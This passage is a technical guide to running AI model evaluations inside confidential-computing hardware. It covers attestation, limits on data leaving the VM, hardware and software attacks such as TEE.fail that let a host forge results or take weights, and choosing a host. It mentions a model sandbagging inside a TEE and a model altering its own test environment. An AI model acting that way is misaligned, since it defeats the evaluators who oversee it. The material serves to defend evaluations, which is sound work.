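Until then, the evaluator can send the same harmless questions to the attested VM and to the public service and compare the answers. A large difference would justify asking the developer for an explanation. It wouldn't prove a substitution, because the public service may add hidden instructions or filters that change the answers. Similar answers wouldn't rule out a small change to the weights.

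Attestation also doesn't show that a test is well designed, and running a model inside a TEE doesn't stop it from deliberately underperforming. Keeping the questions secret during the run doesn't show that they were absent from the training data. AVERI's use of prompts that no model had processed is better evidence of that, though it depends on how carefully the prompt writers kept them secret.

A developer could also run several evaluations and publish only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one laboratory had tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. The evaluator can make this harder by entering each run in a public log before releasing the test-set key. A run with no published result would then be visible, even if the host operator had cut the power.

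### What can leave the VM

The evaluator's program needs the model's answers, but it shouldn't have access to the weight files or the network. The agreed program can run the evaluator's program in a sandbox and release only text up to a fixed size. With a limit of 100 MB per run, somebody would need 10,500 runs to copy out 1.05 TB of weights. Anthropic is considering a similar limit on outgoing traffic from servers that hold decrypted weights.

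A size limit protects the weights file better than it protects the model's capabilities, because the evaluator could train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. Schnabl and colleagues list extracting a model through prompts as an unsolved problem. The developer can limit the number of questions or forbid such training in the contract.

Answers can also reveal the evaluator's questions to the developer, because they often repeat parts of the question. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype releases only a combined score. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the full answers and judged them. Full answers help an evaluator understand why a model failed, but the developer can't search them for smuggled weights without learning the questions. A reasonable compromise is to send the full answers to the evaluator, subject to the size limit, and give the developer only an overall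 score.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues would allow this if the hidden code calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the VM. A software tool checks the hidden code and attests to the result. This blocks direct copying over the network, but the size limit is still necessary because hidden code could encode a secret in something it is allowed to release, such as the wording or order of the answers.

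### When to attest again

A report describes the machine's state when the hardware signed the report. Trask and colleagues give the example of a VM with remote login enabled, where an administrator could pass attestation and then log in and change the code. With TDX, nothing hashes a program again once it is running, so even a new report wouldn't reveal a change made only in the program's memory. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if an advanced model altered its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the VM would halt, but TDX evidence doesn't work that way.

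Attestation evidence that was true when it was produced is dangerous if an attacker can reuse it later. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta's server had produced reports with no timestamp and no nonce from the client. An attacker who broke into one VM once could have saved its report and TLS keys and reused them indefinitely.

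The two sides should repeat the composite check at these points:

| When | What a new report can reveal |
|---|---|
| Immediately before each key release | A restarted VM, a changed GPU or an old report |
| At regular intervals during the run | A change in the GPU's run-time state, a replaced TDX module or a newly revoked certificate |
| After any restart, link error or change of GPU | A different machine or image |
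| Before the program signs the results | Whether the VM that produced the results still meets the policy |

Hourly checks on a 100-hour run would produce 100 CPU quotes and 800 GPU reports, so both sides need to automate them.

The agreed program can add a marker to RTMR3 when it receives the first secret, which makes repeated reports more useful. Software can't remove the marker, so a VM that has already handled secret files can't produce a quote that looks like one from a fresh start. The developer can refuse to give such a VM another key.

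After a failed check, the evaluator can discard every answer since the last good report. The developer can't recall leaked weights, so it needs the run to stop quickly. The agreed program could wipe the weights unless the developer renews its permission every hour, although an attacker who controlled the program could ignore this rule. Hourly renewal would also let the developer end a test that seemed to be going badly, so the program shouldn't show the developer any scores until the run is over.

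## Judging what a hostile host operator can still do

Every check so far depends on a signature from the CPU. A host operator who copies the signing key can write and sign their own report. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can copy the key using less than $1,000 of equipment.

Model evaluation is a hard case because the developer being evaluated may have physical access to the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. In an ordinary cloud, these are three different organizations, and the cloud company has little reason to attack a customer. A developer that hosts its own evaluation runs the chip and also has a motive to cheat.

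### What TEE.fail showed

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The attack requires an interposer on the memory bus and control of the host's system software, both of which a host operator can arrange. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

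The researchers tested the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, so the developer can't avoid the problem by choosing a different recent Intel server.

| Target | What the researchers obtained | What it means for the evaluation |
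|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX and SGX | The platform key that certifies attestation keys | The operator can sign a quote with any measurements |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | A passing GPU attestation, borrowed from another computer, for work that ran without protection | Good GPU reports don't show where the weights go |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Signing keys from an encryption library inside a confidential VM | The VM's own keys are at risk, even if AMD's attestation key is safe |
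| Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX | The network's master key, by way of a private key in one machine's enclave | Replacing Intel's keys would not stop the attack |

The Intel machine was fully patched and had the status UpToDate, so the patch check described earlier would have accepted it.

With a stolen Intel key, the host operator could forge a quote with the right measurements without starting the agreed VM, attach eight borrowed GPU reports and insert its own public key. The developer would then encrypt the weight key to the operator's public key. If the developer is the operator, it could obtain the test questions in the same way, then sign a final quote for a made-up score.

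The researchers tested two applications built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. The researchers didn't break NVIDIA's hardware, and in both cases the GPU attestation was genuine but came from a different computer.

Intel summarizes two other attacks from 2025 that affected SGX on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap used a passive interposer to work out protected data from its ciphertext, which could expose attestation keys. Battering RAM used an active interposer to read and write protected memory.

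### Why the signatures failed

The first cause is that the processors' memory encryption is deterministic. Under one key, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose that a program writes three values to one address (the ciphertexts are invented):

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Randomized encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0000 | 7f3a | 7f3a |
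| Second | ffff | c218 | c218 |
| Third | 0000 | 7f3a | 09be |

Deterministic encryption lets an observer tell when two values are the same without breaking the cipher. These repetitions can reveal a secret key if a program handles the key in predictable pieces.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed the design to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told them that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors.

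Intel (2026) suggests that software can mix random values into sensitive data each time it writes the data, though this uses extra memory. The developer and the evaluator could do this in their own program, but they can't change the Intel enclave that holds the platform key.

The host operator already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so it can read them by capturing a key of a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights from memory.

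The second cause is the missing link between a GPU's report and a particular VM. Measured software in the VM can provide that link, but an operator with a forged quote can claim to run that software without running it. A hardware link to the VM would prevent the operator from using reports from another customer's GPUs. The operator could still attach its own GPUs to an unprotected VM, read the session keys there and forge the CPU's attestation.

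### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside their threat models. Intel hasn't assigned WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability, and it says TEE.fail doesn't change its position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

Intel had described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, so this isn't an excuse it invented afterwards. But its more general descriptions of TDX sound more reassuring. Intel's TDX white paper says that TDX strengthens defences against limited forms of physical attack on memory. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection from "simple physical attack", such as memory probing, among TDX's objectives.

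The technical paper that Intel revised in April 2026 is more precise. It distinguishes two modes of TDX:

| Physical attacker's aim | Logical integrity mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read memory | Partial protection | Partial protection |
| Alter memory | No protection | Partial protection |
| Restore old contents | No protection | No protection |

"Partial" protection against reading means that encryption helps against an attacker who sees each ciphertext only once, for example by removing the memory modules from a server, but not against one who watches the memory as it changes, as in TEE.fail.

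Cryptographic integrity mode adds a short code to each block of memory to detect alterations. Intel recommends it as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The two sides should ask the host to turn it on, although it takes up some of the space reserved for error correction and doesn't prevent TEE.fail.

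The replies also leave a gap in NVIDIA's design, which relies on the CPU maker to protect DDR memory. As a result, no vendor promises to stop a probe that costs less than one of the server's GPUs.

By autumn 2026, the main change was in guidance. *TEE Anchor*, from September, still calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel now advises customers to find out who physically protects a machine and has introduced a way for owners to identify their machines.

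Stolen keys are hard to revoke because they produce normal signatures, so Intel can't revoke one until somebody discovers and reports the theft. In a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked how to recover a machine after such a leak and how long recovery takes. Elod also noted that an attacker could steal a key months or years before a server is installed. The post had no replies.

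### Four possible hosts

The vendors assume that somebody trustworthy guards the server. Whether that is true depends on the host.

| Host | Who can open the server | Main danger | Does the vendors' assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer's staff | Stolen questions, forged results | No, from the evaluator's side |
| An independent cloud | The cloud's staff | A corrupt insider or a government order | Mostly |
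| The evaluator alone | The evaluator's staff | Stolen weights | No, from the developer's side |
| A jointly controlled site | Nobody without both sides present | Collusion, or a break-in between checks | Yes, if the controls work |

**The developer's own site** is the worst case for the evaluator. Chuang and colleagues advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, which here means trusting the company under test. Attestation still has some value, because the developer would have to tamper with hardware deliberately instead of quietly editing a results file, and that requires planning and involves people who might later talk. But attestation isn't proof, especially when a poor result could delay a valuable product.

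**An independent cloud** fits the vendors' assumption better. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. According to the post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Getting the equipment in and out would be harder than the attack, and several people would probably notice.

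The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on making the company's VM firmware more transparent. She argues that trying to remove the host from the trust boundary is a mistake. In her view, confidential computing is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and a cloud company that stole from customers would destroy its own business. This is a good argument for relying on a cloud company that has no stake in the result, but it doesn't apply to a developer that stands to gain from a better score.

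Governments are a separate concern. According to the post, US authorities can demand data from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer. Its example is the national security letter, of which the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post defines these letters as demands for records, so their number is little evidence of how often a government could make a company tamper with a server. A developer worried about a particular state should still avoid hosts under that state's control.

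The cloud also has to be independent of the developer. In Google's 2026 pilot, one company owned both the model and the cloud, so the host belonged in the table's first row.

If the evaluator alone controlled the site, it could use the same attack to take the weights. A jointly controlled site avoids giving either side that opportunity.

### Attacks that need only software

A host operator can also attack a confidential VM through software, without opening the server. According to the same forum post, vendors can patch the vulnerabilities behind software attacks with microcode and firmware updates, but not those behind attacks on the memory bus. In Intel's process, which its *Platform Security Guidance* calls TCB Recovery, the company adds the corrected components to the trusted computing base, and relying parties can use attestation to check for them.

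The table groups the main attacks by class. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists the examples in the first three rows.

| Class | Example | Status or response |
|---|---|---|
| Watching encrypted memory from the host | HyperTheft, which extracted model weights | Intel blocks such reads by host software, and AMD's Zen 5 can hide the ciphertext |
| Interfering with a running VM | CacheWarp on SEV-SNP, Heckler and TDXdown on TDX | Patchable class; require the latest security version |
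| Loading malicious microcode | A flaw in AMD's signature check, found by Google | Patchable class; require a version that includes AMD's fix |
| Supplying malicious hardware tables | BadAML | Measure the tables and compare them with approved values |
| Extracting AMD's root secret | An attack on EPYC Milan | Don't use Milan |

BadAML shows why the verifier shouldn't ignore RTMR0. The attack puts code in the host's ACPI tables, and that code can reach the VM's private memory. According to the forum post, the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. The post also says that Google publishes no signed reference values for its ACPI tables, so on Google Cloud the two sides would have to inspect the tables and agree on the values themselves.

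The Milan attack is the most serious because firmware updates don't restore trust. Like NVIDIA's GPUs, AMD's processors derive their attestation keys from a root secret and the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to install old firmware, but doesn't need physical access. With the secret, the attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest.

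Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. NVIDIA lists Milan as supported for Protected PCIe, so a machine could meet NVIDIA's requirements and still have a forgeable CPU report. The agreed policy should explicitly reject Milan.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing nearby cells. The 2026 Rowhammer results on GPUs involved cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 use HBM, so we can't tell from those results whether the example machine is vulnerable. The attacker would also need to run a program on the GPU. The host operator can't do that while all eight GPUs belong to the confidential VM, but the evaluator's program might attempt the attack, which is another reason to keep it in a sandbox. For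 the CPU's memory, Intel says cryptographic integrity mode gives better protection against Rowhammer.

### Proving that a cloud runs the machine

Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. According to the forum post, anyone can download Google's published VM firmware and run it on a TDX server at home. The resulting evidence looks like evidence from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign a statement that the processor belongs to it.

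Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) adds such a statement. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its software equivalent that records what a machine boots. The check works like this:

1. The cloud company certifies the TPM as part of its infrastructure.
2. The confidential VM obtains a signed report from the TPM and a quote from the CPU.
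3. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the boot measurements that appear in both.
4. If they match and the keys link the two reports, the verifier accepts that the VM runs on the cloud company's hardware.

The design has two versions. In an ordinary cloud VM, the provider operates a virtual TPM, and the link depends on the provider running it honestly. On a bare-metal server, where the customer installs the hypervisor, a physical TPM also records the host's software. The second version gives stronger evidence because it doesn't require trusting the host's software. The researchers built it on Google Cloud servers with TDX. It doesn't yet work in the same way with SEV-SNP, which lacks the run-time registers used in the comparison.

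DCEA assumes that the cloud company won't attack its own servers, since it would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from an attack. If the developer owned the data centre, it would be certifying its own TPM, and the evaluator couldn't use that TPM to tell whether anyone had tampered with the server.

The security proof also assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's signature, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has already stolen a key from another machine. The developer and the evaluator also need to check which processor signed the quote.

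### Registering the machine

Each Intel and AMD processor with these features has a unique identifier that a verifier can obtain from the attestation evidence. Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers keep a list of processors known to be in safe places and refuse all others. If an attacker forges a quote with a key stolen from another machine, the key's certificate identifies that machine, and the verifier rejects the quote.

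Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format. A cloud company, a fleet manager or the owner signs the statement, not Intel. The signer needn't be the owner, so an evaluator could inspect a developer's server and sign a statement about it.

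Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, and the format has no built-in way to withdraw a statement early, so a statement used for an evaluation should expire soon after the run. According to the forum post, the tools for POE weren't yet available, but in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel later announced the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers.

*TEE Anchor* does the same job with ordinary certificates and also covers AMD and Arm processors. Its check added about 5 milliseconds on TDX. The organization that registered a machine can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key, the VLEK, that links a report to the company. According to Shen and Qin, AMD delivers this key through a channel that relies on the processor's attestation key, so the VLEK probably doesn't make Milan safe.

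According to the forum post, Microsoft Azure links its VMs to Azure through a certified virtual TPM, but outsiders can't match the software layer beneath the guest to its published source code. Google had no such link for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs but was working on one. Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal had none either. This may have changed, so it is worth checking again before choosing a cloud.

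Registration identifies the machine but can't show what someone has done to it. An owner could register a server honestly and attack it the next day. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organization's own machines.

### Inspecting and guarding the server

If the developer hosts the test, the evaluator needs evidence about the building and the server as well as the processor. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, sends witnesses to confirm that a machine is where its operator claims. It keeps a shared register, and its members vote on additions. It also plans to introduce continuous monitoring, but according to the forum post, only the witness visits were in operation.

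For one eight-GPU server, the developer and the evaluator can arrange something stricter:

1. Staff from both sides inspect the memory slots, the GPU connections and the rest of the server for added devices.
2. They perform a factory reset of the Intel platform, which gives it a new identity.
3. Both sides record the new identifier and sign short-lived statements about it.
4. They seal the server and lock it in a cage that neither side can open alone.
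5. Guards or cameras watch the cage until the run is over and the VM has shut down.
6. Both sides check the seals and the recordings before they accept the results.

The reset is meant to address keys stolen before the inspection. According to the forum post, it invalidates old ownership statements, and forged quotes under the old identity no longer match the current ones. The two sides should ask Intel to confirm the exact procedure for their server, since Elod's question about combining a reset with an inspection and physical seals went unanswered.

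Seals alone are weak protection, because they show tampering only when someone inspects them, and by then the weights or the questions may have leaked. Continuous guarding therefore matters more than a careful inspection at the end.

Each remedy makes the two sides depend on somebody new:

| Remedy | Added to the trusted parties | Value when the developer is the host |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud company's physical security and certificates, and the TPM | Very little |
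| POE or TEE Anchor | Whoever signs for the machine and whoever guards it | Some, if the evaluator also signs |
| AMD's VLEK | The cloud company | None, unless AMD has registered the developer as a cloud provider |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Its witnesses and voting members | Some, if they are independent |
| Inspection and seals | The inspectors and the maker of the seals | Good for finding earlier tampering |
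| Joint custody | Both sides' guards, and the owner of the site | High, if neither side can enter alone |

### Choosing a host for the example

For the trillion-parameter model, the best choice is a locked cage in a data centre that neither the developer nor the evaluator owns, with the server registered by both. The data centre's staff then have no stake in the score, and neither party can open the server alone. This costs more than renting a machine online, but the evaluation needs only one server for a few days.

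An ordinary cloud provider without a special cage is a reasonable second choice if it has no financial tie to the developer and provides evidence that the machine is its own. The developer has to decide whether to trust the provider's guards with its weights. Many developers already do, because they train or serve their models on rented machines.

If the developer refuses to let the weights leave its building, the evaluator should ask for joint custody of the machine there. Without joint custody, the evaluator should use a test set it could do without if it leaked, and state in its published findings that the developer had physical control of the machine.
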